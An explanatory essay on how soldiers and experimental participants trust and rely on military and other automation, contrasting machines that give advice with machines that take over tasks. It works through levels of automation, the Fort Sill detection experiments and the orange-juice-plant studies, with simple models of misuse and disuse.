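# Trust in military automation that gives advice and automation that takes over tasks

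## Taking a machine's advice and handing it a task

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. The US military has used aircraft autopilots, missile guidance and highly automated missile defences for decades, with people setting the goals, supervising the machines and authorising lethal force (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, *Trusted Partners*, 2021).

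Some of this automation gives advice in the form of a judgement or recommendation, and a person makes the decision. Commanders already use software that estimates the collateral damage of a strike (the harm to civilians and their property), as Mayer (2023) notes in *Trusting machine intelligence*. The commander still decides whether to order the strike, alter it or call it off.

Other automation performs a task that a person could do instead, so someone has to decide which of them does it, a decision called task allocation. For example, the US Army has shown interest in supply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and uncrewed trucks follow. Whoever sends out such a convoy assigns a machine to drive the following trucks for the whole journey. According to Konaev and colleagues, RAND researchers estimated that this would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice.

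People seem to respond differently to a machine that advises them and one that takes over their task. In a US Army research programme around the year 2000, people who saw a machine's answer before giving their own accepted too many of its mistakes, yet most people who could hand the task to a more accurate machine refused. Perhaps people trust a machine more readily when it advises them than when it replaces them. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including when people saw the machine's answers, and those differences might explain the contrast just as well. Telling these explanations apart requires a clear idea of what trust is, and of what taking advice and handing over a task each demand of a person.

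### The range of military automation

Six kinds of system cover most of the range. They differ in what a person still decides and when.

| Kind of automation | What the machine does | What the human decides | When the human decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification aids | Scan an image or signal and mark or name what they find | Whether the object is there, what it is, and what to do about it | At each sighting, often within seconds |
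| Target-recommendation software | Sorts intelligence data and proposes people, places or objects to strike | Whether the proposal is sound and lawful, and whether to attack | At each proposal, before the strike |
| Planning aids | Generate and compare routes or courses of action and estimate their results | Which plan to adopt, and with what changes | Before an operation and at each revision |
| Aircraft automation | Flies, navigates or manages the aircraft's systems | Which functions to switch on, with what settings, and when to take them back | Before or during flight; one decision covers a stretch of flying |
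| Uncrewed vehicles | Drive, fly or sail a route and operate sensors | The mission, its limits, when to step in, and usually any use of weapons | Before departure, then when something unexpected happens |
| Automatic air defence | Tracks and classifies incoming objects, computes an interception and, in some modes, fires | The operating mode and, in some modes, whether to allow or stop an engagement | The mode in advance; each engagement within seconds or minutes |

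Identification aids, target-recommendation software and planning aids normally give advice, while aircraft automation and uncrewed vehicles take over tasks. Air defence systems can do either. The American Patriot and Aegis systems have modes that recommend an engagement and modes that carry one out.

The boundaries between advising and taking over a task are less firm in practice than they look in a table. Planning aids, whose use is expanding, are a good example. Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that in October 2026 the Army announced contracts worth $93.6 million with nine companies for applications in its Next Generation Command and Control software. Software of this broad kind can just suggest a plan, or it can also help carry it out. Mayer describes Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in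 which software takes stock of the available crewed and uncrewed forces, generates courses of action for a commander to choose from, and then helps coordinate the forces. By choosing a plan, the commander both takes the software's advice and hands over part of the work of running the plan.

Target recommendation can also shift from advice to a delegated task without anyone choosing a new mode. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026). The worry extends to programmes such as Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting effort. If proposals arrive faster than anyone can check them, the officer who signs them off still makes the decision on paper, but has in effect handed target selection to the software and may never have considered whether to do so.

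With uncrewed vehicles, it is at least easy to see how tasks are divided between people and machines. Forterra's self-driving technology appeared on Hypercraft's Razorback ground vehicle in October 2026, as Ceder (2026) reported in *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions*. The US Air Force's Skyborg programme envisaged cheap autonomous drones flying with crewed fighters, so that the force could send sensors ahead and accept the loss of some aircraft to protect others. The chief executive of Rivet, a startup that makes smart glasses, has a more distant idea and imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent that in turn commands the robots and drones, according to Terrill (2026) in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*. The soldier would then also be delegating the assignment of tasks.

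Labels such as "autonomous" do little to distinguish systems that give advice from systems that take over tasks, so it is more useful to ask what the person still decides. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Advice is also not necessarily safer than delegation just because a person stays in charge. Mayer divides military AI into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support, and argues that the potential consequences of misplaced trust grow in that order. They are greatest for decision support because a commander who relies on it also relies on the data analysis and autonomous units underneath. But the ranking reflects the level of command as much as the form of automation, since a poor recommendation can affect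 a whole campaign if it goes to a general but only one shot if it goes to a rifleman.

### Which functions, and how far

The standard scheme for describing such mixtures comes from Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They start from a simple picture of how a person deals with a situation: the person takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and does it. Designers can automate any of the four corresponding functions:

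1. Information acquisition is the sensing and gathering of data, as when a camera turns by itself towards movement.
2. Information analysis draws inferences from the data. Software that classifies a warm shape as a person, or predicts where an aircraft will be in a minute, does this.
3. Decision and action selection picks among possible actions, for instance by ranking which of several threats to engage first.
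4. Action implementation carries out the choice: the motor turns the gun, or the autopilot banks the aircraft.

Each function can have its own degree of automation, from none to complete. A system may sense and analyze almost fully automatically but leave every action to a person, as most advice systems do. Designers can divide the work finely, as in fire control, the aiming of weapons. In June 2026 the US Army reported a successful test of software that helps vehicle-mounted weapons shoot down drones while both vehicle and drone are moving (Sampson, 2026, *US Army tests fire control software that helps moving vehicles kill drones*). Helping to hit a moving drone is a separate function from choosing which drone to shoot or deciding whether to shoot at all.

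Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set out ten levels of automation for decision and action selection. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it allows the person a limited time for a veto and then acts. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

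At levels 2 to 4, the machine gives advice. From level 7 up, it takes over the task. Levels 5 and 6 lie in between and matter a great deal in military systems. At level 5 (approval mode), the machine acts only if the human agrees. At level 6 (veto mode), it acts unless the human stops it in time.

Approval mode keeps a central feature of advice, since the person has to respond to every case, but it changes the effort involved. Agreeing may take one keystroke, because the machine does the rest, while disagreeing may mean finding an alternative and carrying it out by hand. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, opens with a civil accident that shows how serious the consequences of that keystroke can be. In December 1995, an American Airlines crew descending through a mountain valley towards Cali, Colombia, typed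 part of the code for a radio beacon near the city. The flight computer's advice was a list of matching beacons, and the crew selected the top entry, which was a beacon at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The selection made the computer begin turning the aircraft towards that beacon, and the aircraft struck a mountainside.

In veto mode, the machine acts unless the person stops it, so an observer can't easily tell why the person did nothing. A gunner who lets the countdown run out may have checked the target and agreed, trusted the system so much that checking seemed pointless, or been looking at another screen. Veto mode still gives the person a chance to judge each case, but if the window is short or there are many cases, the person may not have time to do so, and the system then works much as it would at level 7.

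Military writers often describe the same differences by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the decision loop. A person in the loop has to act before the machine can proceed, while a person on the loop supervises and can step in. Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, whose 2015 paper Mayer summarises, treated this as only one dimension of autonomy, alongside the machine's complexity and the type of function it performs. A landmine and a self-driving truck can both operate with nobody in the loop, so knowing this about a machine is little help in deciding how to trust it.

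A designer can fix the level of automation permanently, or a commander can set it for a mission. Engineers call automation adaptable if the operator can change the level during the work, and adaptive if the system changes it by itself to suit the operator's needs. Handing a task to the machine on the operator's own initiative is called delegation. Doing so because the system suggested it is called prompted handover, a hybrid in which the machine advises on who should do the task.

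### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour. A person relies on an adviser by following its advice, on a machine that has a task by leaving it in charge, and on a system in veto mode by not intervening.

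Other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying. Lee and See separate the stages with a framework from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A pilot may believe that the autopilot has held its altitude well on past flights, feel able to count on it, intend to switch it on, and then do so. The sequence can break at any point. The pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, or may find that setting it up is more work than flying by hand. Conversely, an overloaded pilot may engage an autopilot he distrusts. People's use of a machine is therefore only indirect evidence of how far they trust it, so researchers also use questionnaires and, in some studies, physiological measures such as brain activity.

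Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Designers and managers can also cause failures by automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, which Parasuraman and Riley called "abuse".

Judging over-reliance requires a standard for how much reliance is appropriate. Dzindolet and colleagues use the choice of a rational decision maker, who relies on an aid when that gives the better expected result and ignores it otherwise. Misuse is then relying on automation when not relying on it would give a better result, and disuse is not relying on it when relying on it would. Lee and See give examples of both. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off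 course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost their potential benefits.

Whether reliance is appropriate depends partly on calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it distrust, which may lead to disuse. They also describe resolution, which is how much a person's trust varies with the system's capability. Suppose an aid identifies 95% of vehicles correctly in open desert and 60% under trees. A soldier who trusts it about equally in both places has poor resolution, even if that level of trust is right on average. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function. An operator might have good reason to trust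 an air defence system to track objects but not to classify them.

Trust that is right on average may be enough for someone deciding whether to hand a machine a whole run of cases. Someone who takes its advice case by case can gain much more from good resolution, because they decide each time whether to follow the advice, and the best choice may change.

Konaev and colleagues define trust as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish tasks, which covers both advice and delegated tasks. They chose this definition to include robots, virtual assistants and software that the user never sees. They also cite evidence that trust develops differently across these forms, which complicates any comparison of the two arrangements in the field. Advice often comes from software on a screen, while the machine that takes over a task may be a truck or an aircraft,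 so a difference in trust could come from the machine's physical form rather than from its role.

### One judgement per case, or one for many

An operator who receives advice from a machine has to judge each case. If the machine reports a hostile vehicle behind the ridge, for example, she has to decide whether to go by the report or her own impression. Allocating a task instead requires one judgement that covers many cases, about whether the operator or the machine will do better over the next hour or the next two hundred images.

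Dzindolet and colleagues propose that operators compare the perceived reliability of the machine with the perceived reliability of doing the task by hand. The result is relative trust, or trust in the machine compared with trust in oneself. On this account, improving a machine will not increase its use until the operator believes it is better at the task than she is, even if she already knows it is excellent.

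People may also make the comparison less often than they could. Dzindolet and colleagues review experiments by Lee and Neville Moray in which participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant. Participants could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time, but they rarely did so within a session, even after a subsystem had failed.

An example shows why the difference matters. An operator must repeatedly judge whether a target is present. In half the cases she is sure of her answer, and she is right in 95% of them. In the other half she is unsure and is right in 55%, barely better than chance. Overall, she is right in 75% of cases. She also has an aid that is right in 80% of cases in each half, and its errors are independent of hers.

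| What the operator does | Right when sure | Right when unsure | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the task and ignores the aid | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Hands the task to the machine | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Takes advice only when unsure | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Takes advice only when sure | 80% | 55% | 67.5% |

Handing the task to the machine scores five points higher than keeping it. Taking advice can beat both, since the operator can defer to the machine only on the cases it handles better. But advice also produces the worst result in the table if she follows it on the wrong cases. No operator would do exactly that on purpose, but it is easy to imagine one who follows the aid somewhat too often on the easy cases and not often enough on the hard ones.

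The general formula is short. Let *u* be the share of her unsure cases on which she goes by the aid, and *s* the share of her sure cases on which she does so. Each unsure case that she gives up gains 25 percentage points (from 55 to 80) and each sure case loses 15 (from 95 to 80). Since each kind makes up half the total, her overall accuracy in percent is

75 + 12.5*u* − 7.5*s*.

Advice does better than a complete handover only when 12.5*u* − 7.5*s* is greater than 5, where *u* and *s* are the shares of unsure and sure cases in which the operator defers to the machine. If she never defers when she is sure, she has to defer on more than 40% of her unsure cases. If she defers on 60% of the unsure cases and 40% of the sure ones, she is right to defer more often when unsure, but she still ends up at 79.5%, slightly below what the machine would have achieved alone. So advice can do best, but only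 if the operator knows when to take it. In this example the machine's reliability never changes, so knowing when to take its advice depends only on whether her self-confidence rises and falls with her real accuracy.

The advantage also depends on the aid doing well on the cases she finds hard. If the aid is instead right on 95% of the cases she is sure about and 65% of the rest, its average is still 80%, but taking its advice only when unsure now also gives 80%, no better than handing over the task. These figures measure only accuracy. An operator who takes advice has to look at every case, while one who hands over the task can turn to something else, which may matter more to a soldier under fire than a few points of accuracy.

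Dzindolet and colleagues scored misuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid has erred, and disuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid was right. By these measures, the operator who takes advice only when unsure appears to over-trust the machine badly, even though her 87.5% accuracy is the best in the table. When the aid errs, she errs on all her unsure cases, because she follows its advice, and on 5% of her sure ones, which averages 52.5%. When the aid is right, she errs only on 5% of her sure cases, which averages 2.5% overall. A misuse score higher than the disuse score can therefore result from sensible use of an imperfect aid. Judging whether the reliance did harm requires a comparison with what the person could have achieved alone.

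## The Fort Sill soldier-detection experiments

In the US Army experiments, people tried to spot a camouflaged soldier in a photograph. They followed a machine's advice too readily, yet refused to let a machine replace them when it was better at the task. Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Lawton, Oklahoma, ran the experiments with colleagues including Linda Pierce of the Army Research Laboratory at neighbouring Fort Sill. New devices for telling friend from foe had prompted the work, and the researchers wanted to know whether gunners would rely on them sensibly.

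College students viewed about 200 slides of Fort Sill terrain on a computer, each for about three quarters of a second. About half of the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well hidden. For each slide, the students reported whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. A "contrast detector" also displayed either the word "present" with a red circle or the word "absent" with a green one. The experimenters described it as a computer routine that scanned the photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being.

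### The two versions of the task

In the advice version, the detector's result appeared before the student answered. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) tested 91 students on 226 slides. Some worked without help, and the rest had a detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The experimenters told students early on how reliable their detector was and gave them unlimited time for each answer. They also said that missing a soldier was as serious an error as reporting one who wasn't there.

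The students' probability of error was .27 on slides where the detector was wrong, which the researchers used as their measure of misuse, and .13 on slides where it was right, their measure of disuse. They concluded that misuse was more common, whichever detector the students had.

These figures come from signal detection theory, which combines the answers with the confidence ratings, as Dzindolet and colleagues explain in their framework report. They are therefore not simple counts of wrong answers. The error rate is roughly the chance that a student comparing a slide with a soldier to one without would be more inclined to see a soldier in the empty slide.

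In the allocation version, students judged each slide and rated their confidence before they saw the detector's decision. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered every student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials. Each student had to choose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count, and explain why in writing.

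Among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. Dzindolet and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck. The aid made half as many errors as the student over 200 trials, but 67% of students declined to rely on it. Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students and again found that students were biased towards relying on themselves.

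The choice put at most $5 in coupons at stake. If a student got 40 of the 200 slides wrong and the detector got 20 wrong, choosing her own decisions would cost her about 50 cents on average. Choosing the detector didn't save her any work either, because the researchers had made sure that both options took equal effort. So the allocation version tests whether people will risk a small reward on a machine's judgement, which is only part of handing over a task.

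### How Dzindolet and colleagues explain the results

Dzindolet and colleagues begin their explanation with automation bias, which means using a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term in 1996, saw it as a way to save mental effort. At the extreme, a person accepts the machine's output at once. More often, perhaps, the person just gives it too much weight. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a study of flight planning in which many pilots who received a poor route from an automated planner explored the alternatives less than pilots who received no suggestion.

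Automation bias can affect a decision only if the person sees the detector's verdict before deciding. The allocation version ruled this out by making students choose between the detector and their own judgement before they saw what the detector had found. The researchers argue that the choice therefore depended on relative trust. If a student underestimates the detector or overestimates herself, the detector's perceived utility (how much better it seems than her own judgement) will be too low and she will disuse it. In one experiment, 23% of participants justified their disuse by writing that they trusted the detector less than themselves.

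Other research provides good evidence that overconfidence has this effect. Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes asked people to decide from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could look up the judgements of a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly, but they seldom did. They were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident. Their overconfidence persisted when they were told whether their judgements were correct, and when they were given ordinary feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Only an enhanced form of the second kind of feedback reduced it, and people then relied on the equation more.

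The students at Cameron University expected the machine to be more accurate than a person. In one experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that they would see the contrast detector's decisions during the next 200 trials, and the other half that they would see a previous participant's. They warned everyone that the aid was not perfect. On average, students expected the detector to make 14.19 errors and the human aid to make 46.17, or 93% and 77% correct. (Guessing would produce about 100 errors.) The researchers call this expectation a "bias toward automation", which is easily confused with automation bias but refers to what people expect of a machine before they have used it.

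High expectations may be part of the reason people disuse automated aids. Students in the 2002 experiments rated automated aids above human ones, yet were more likely to disuse the automated aids. Dzindolet and colleagues explain this by assuming that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an expectation that machines will make almost no errors. A detector that makes 20 mistakes in 200 will disappoint someone who expected 14, while a human helper with the same record will have done much better than expected.

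The allocation version may also have made the detector look worse than it was. A student who clearly saw a soldier knows that the detector is wrong when it reports "absent". But when it finds a soldier she missed, she cannot know that it is right unless the experimenter tells her. She will therefore notice its failures on easy slides and overlook many of its successes on hard ones.

People seem to give more weight to a machine's failures than to its successes, even when they can recognise both. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants tried to pick out images they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, they made an initial choice, received a machine's recommendation and then made a final choice. The machine's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

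Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, tried to prevent this loss of trust. In three further studies with the soldier slides, students initially considered the detector trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable detectors. Explaining why the detector might err restored their trust and increased their reliance on it, even when the trust was unwarranted. The explanation apparently made students more forgiving of good and bad detectors alike, although it did not reduce the number of errors. For a designer, offering such an explanation is therefore worthwhile only if the detector is already good enough to deserve more reliance.

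Feedback on performance is more promising, because people can learn from it whether they or the detector perform better. Dzindolet and colleagues report that disuse fell when students learned of the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both. But the 81% who chose themselves over the detector had also received feedback, and the researchers describe disuse as "widespread and difficult to improve".

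One reason may be that some students didn't care much whether they or the detector was more accurate. In one experiment, feedback showed that the detector had made about as many errors as the student. Of the students who got this feedback, 71% justified relying on themselves by writing that they wouldn't earn more by relying on the detector. This explains why they might be indifferent, but not why they preferred to rely on themselves. The researchers suggest that relying on oneself gives an illusion of control.

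Other students felt a moral obligation to be paid for their own work. One wrote that anything earned "should be based on how well I did or didn't do". A student who thinks this way may know that the detector is better, in which case her choice is an intent error, which Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) call an "action error" in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. But moral obligation can hardly explain why students disused machines more than people, since about 44% of participants with a human aid gave a reason of this kind, compared with 17% of those with an automated one.

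The framework also has a motivational part, which draws on research into why people try less hard in groups. Someone who thinks the machine will manage without her has less reason to try. The same is true if her team's performance seems unlikely to affect the outcome, as it might to a soldier when many other teams are fighting the same battle. Making an effort is also harder when a person is tired, bored or busy with other tasks. In all these cases, Dzindolet and colleagues expect less effort, more reliance on the machine and a greater risk of misuse. They expect the reverse when a great deal is at stake. They suggest that in combat misuse may not occur at all and disuse may be the bigger problem. They mention interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off.

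### What the error rates show about reliance

The claim that students misused the detector's advice depends on the gap between .27 and .13, but sensible use of an imperfect aid can also produce such a gap. In the extreme case, a student who always copies the answer of a detector that is right 90% of the time scores 1 for misuse and 0 for disuse. Yet she gets only 10% of slides wrong, which may well be fewer than she would alone.

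A student who ignores the detector has the same error rate whether it is right or wrong, as long as its mistakes don't cluster on the hard slides. Any use of the detector, wise or unwise, will then push her misuse score above her disuse score. The published gap between the two scores therefore shows that the students gave the detector's verdicts some weight, but not that they gave them too much.

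A simple model gives an idea of how much weight that was. Suppose that a student adopts the detector's verdict on a share *w* of the slides, picked at random, and trusts her own eyes on the rest, where her error rate is *e*. Her error rate is then

*w* + (1 − *w*)*e* when the detector is wrong, and

(1 − *w*)*e* when the detector is right.

The difference between the two is *w*, so the published figures give *w* = .27 − .13 = .14 and *e* = .13 ÷ .86, or about .15. The students behaved as if they accepted the detector's answer on about one slide in seven and judged the rest for themselves, so they don't seem to have trusted it blindly.

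Their overall error rate is .13 + .14*a*, where *a* is the detector's own error rate. The table compares this with the results of always copying the detector and always ignoring it. The table is only an illustration, because it applies the same two pooled rates to all three detectors and treats those rates as plain error rates.

| Detector's accuracy | Students' error at the published rates | Error if they always copied | Error if they always ignored it |
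|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4% | 10% | 15.1% to 20% |
| 75% | 16.5% | 25% | 15.1% to 20% |
| 60% | 18.6% | 40% | 15.1% to 20% |

The last column is a range because we can't tell from the published rates which slides the students left to the detector. If those slides were a random selection, the students' error rate without the detector would have been 15.1%. If they were only the slides on which the students would otherwise have had to guess, it would have been .13 + .14 × .5, or 20%.

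With the 90% detector, the students would have made fewer errors if they had copied it. On these figures, they relied on it too little, even though this version is supposed to demonstrate misuse. Copying the 60% detector would have led to many more errors, and they mostly avoided doing so. It is unclear whether their modest reliance on it did any harm. If they deferred at random, their error rate rose from 15.1% to 18.6%, but if they deferred only when guessing, it fell from 20% to 18.6%. Only a comparison with the students who worked without a detector could show which happened.

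More worryingly, Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable detectors. They point out that students received the information about reliability early in the task, and that feedback after every trial might have had more effect. If people rely on good and bad detectors to the same degree, they will probably rely too little on the best and may rely too much on the worst. This would be a failure of calibration, not just over-reliance on advice.

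The same behaviour could also produce the result of the allocation version. Someone who prefers her own judgement on six slides out of seven will probably choose herself if she has to pick one party for all of them. Her error rates make her look too trusting in the advice version and her choice makes her look too distrustful in the allocation version, though her attitude to the machine could be the same in both.

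This doesn't explain away the refusals. Most students who had just learned that the aid made half as many errors as they did still didn't choose it, although they had a good reason to. The evidence for disuse in the allocation version is therefore fairly strong, unlike the evidence for misuse in the advice version.

### Other differences between the versions

The two versions also differed in how good the detector was compared with the students. When students in the allocation version had a detector that was better than they were, their only possible mistake was to choose themselves, so they could not have shown misuse however much they trusted machines. In the advice version, if students alone were right on 80% to 85% of slides, as a rough estimate suggests, the 60% and 75% detectors were worse than the students. Most participants with advice therefore had a machine that they could easily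 rely on too much. This difference alone could account for much of the contrast.

The researchers emphasise the difference in timing, which may well matter, because a person who has already committed herself to an answer might become attached to it. But the advice version was not a very natural setting for automation bias, in which people are thought to rely on automation instead of searching for evidence. The slide disappeared after three quarters of a second, so students had little chance to search further. Evidence from other tasks is also mixed. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite a 2006 experiment in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its verdict came before or after the image they had to judge. However, the crucial question at Fort Sill is whether people had already given an answer when they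 saw the verdict, and that experiment varied only whether they had seen the image.

The versions also differed in how many choices students made. Students who received advice could decide whether to follow the detector on each of more than 200 slides, while those in the allocation version made a single all-or-nothing choice.

The researchers offered a reward for correct decisions in the allocation version and describe none in the advice version. They expect high stakes to make people work harder and rely less on machines, which could increase disuse, but they also predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse in the allocation experiments. These predictions are hard to reconcile. They could both be true if students who had already judged the slides could only put their extra effort into thinking about the allocation choice. The researchers never varied the reward, so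 their experiments can't show whether they are.

Students with little at stake may also be unusually prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts performed tasks that suited their work. Some studies of experts on realistic tasks did find the bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker than in other studies. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the machine's recommendations properly. A gunner deciding whether to fire has a much stronger incentive to do so than a student looking at slides.

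### Ignored advice and unwatched machines

Many experiments with other kinds of advice have found that people rely on it too little, which suggests that advice does not in itself make people over-reliant. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether speckled images contained more orange or more blue. An aid gave its answer before each image, and the experimenters told participants that it was right 93% of the time. In the first of three experiments, participants' accuracy rose from about 84% alone to about 90% with the aid, below the 93% they would have reached by copying it.

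This study also has a better way of judging reliance than the misuse and disuse scores. Bartlett and McCarley measured how well each participant did alone, calculated what various rules for combining person and machine would achieve, and compared these with the participant's actual performance with the aid. One simple rule, "best decides", gives every decision to whichever party is more accurate. Participants fell short of this rule in all three experiments, although the shortfall in the third narrowly missed the study's statistical threshold. So people who could overrule the aid's advice did somewhat worse than if they had handed it the whole task.

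In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, which should have helped participants decide when to overrule it, but they did no better with the number than without it. In the third experiment, awarding points for correct answers and deducting them for errors made no obvious difference either.

*Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 127 participants that varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. People with an aid always did worse than they could have with the best possible strategy. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when an aid can help most. According to the paper, people fail to increase their dependence enough as the aid improves or the task gets harder. The Fort Sill students fit this pattern well, since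 they treated 60% and 90% detectors similarly.

Merritt, Sinha and colleagues also found disuse of advice in *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*. Their participants screened X-ray images with simultaneous advice from a machine and from what they believed was another person, and heavily disused both advisers. In Sieck and Arkes's study, participants mostly neglected an adviser that they had to consult on their own initiative.

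In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, advice improved people's accuracy with little misuse. The 24 participants each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close to each other, either alone or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. They had far more practice than the Fort Sill students, which may have helped, but the task was also different.

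People can misuse machines that take over a task, though the allocation version might suggest otherwise. Dzindolet and colleagues review experiments in which participants performed two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. Participants over-relied on the automation when its reliability stayed constant, whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. When its reliability alternated between these levels every ten minutes, they relied on it appropriately. They also did not over-rely on it when monitoring was their only task.

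In those experiments the machine already had the task, so nobody had to decide to hand it over. Who has the task at the start may matter more than whether the machine advises or acts. Parasuraman and Riley, whose argument Dzindolet and colleagues adopt, observed that people tend to leave things as they are if switching between manual and automatic control takes a lot of effort. This can lead to misuse if the machine starts with the task and disuse if the person does. In the allocation version, switching took no effort, but the students had just judged 200 slides themselves, and choosing the detector meant setting all of that work aside.

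## Why operators keep a task the machine does better

The Fort Sill students could choose only once between themselves and the detector. Many operators can switch between manual and automatic control, as participants could in Lee and Moray's simulated orange-juice plant. The plant had three subsystems: a pump that fed in the juice, a steam pump and a steam heater. Participants ran it for two hours a day on three days, and one subsystem failed from time to time. After each session, they rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in running the plant by hand.

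Drzakowski (2005) recounts in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* that Lee and Moray at first found people used automatic controllers less when they trusted them more. Lee and Moray suggested this happened because most participants were running the plant by hand when a fault occurred, and some then switched to the automation just to try something else. The relationship was also weak. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists correlations of about −.2, from only 18 participants.

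Lee and Moray then proposed that the choice depends on trust minus self-confidence. They tested this in a second experiment, in which some faults affected manual control of the feed pump and others affected automatic control. When manual control was faulty, participants' self-confidence fell, their trust in the automatic controller rose, and they tended to use it more. For each subsystem, participants used automatic control more when their trust exceeded their self-confidence by a wider margin.

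Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, modelled these choices over time. In outline, a model of this kind has the form

automatic control now = *a* × (automatic control before) + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + individual bias + error,

where *a* measures how far people stick to what they were doing and *b* how strongly they respond to the difference. Lee's model explained from 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used each controller. That is a lot, but trust and self-confidence can't take all the credit, because the model also gave each operator a personal leaning towards manual or automatic control. In a further experiment, these leanings matched the operators' general attitudes to automation.

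Participants also sometimes kept manual control even though they rated their trust in the machine above their self-confidence. Drzakowski reports this in 25% of early trials and 13% of later ones. Lee and Moray thought the participants might have been exploring. The two ratings are also on separate scales, so a person who gives a 7 for trust and a 6 for self-confidence may not think the machine is better.

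### Staying with manual control

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators rarely switched between manual and automatic control, and that when they did, they mostly switched to manual. They did so when a fault made automatic control impossible, but when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

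Effort doesn't explain this, because engaging the automation took as many keystrokes as a manual command. Simple inertia doesn't explain it well either, since it should have kept people in automatic control as firmly as in manual. The two kinds of fault weren't quite equivalent, though, because an operator whose automatic controller has stopped working has to do something, while one struggling by hand can hope to do better in the next minute.

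The preference for manual control varies between studies. In a similar experiment by Bonnie Muir and Moray with a simulated milk plant, participants preferred manual control so strongly that the researchers added a small penalty for using it in their next study. With the penalty, participants who trusted the automation more also used it more (a correlation of .71, but from six participants). *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with undergraduates, who used automatic control more often than manual. People may have become more used to automation since the 1990s, but a difference in the participants or the procedure could also explain the result.

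### Appraisal errors and intent errors

An operator may keep a task that the machine does better because she doesn't know that it does. This is an appraisal error, in which she misjudges the value of doing the task herself, of leaving it to the machine, or both. She may also know that the machine is better and keep the task anyway, which is an intent error. Beck and colleagues add a third possibility, the recognition error, in which she doesn't realise that she has a choice.

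Appraisal errors and intent errors need different remedies. Accurate feedback on how well the operator and the machine perform should correct an appraisal error, but it can't correct an intent error, because the operator already has that information. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce tried scenario training as a remedy for intent errors in a 2007 target-detection study.

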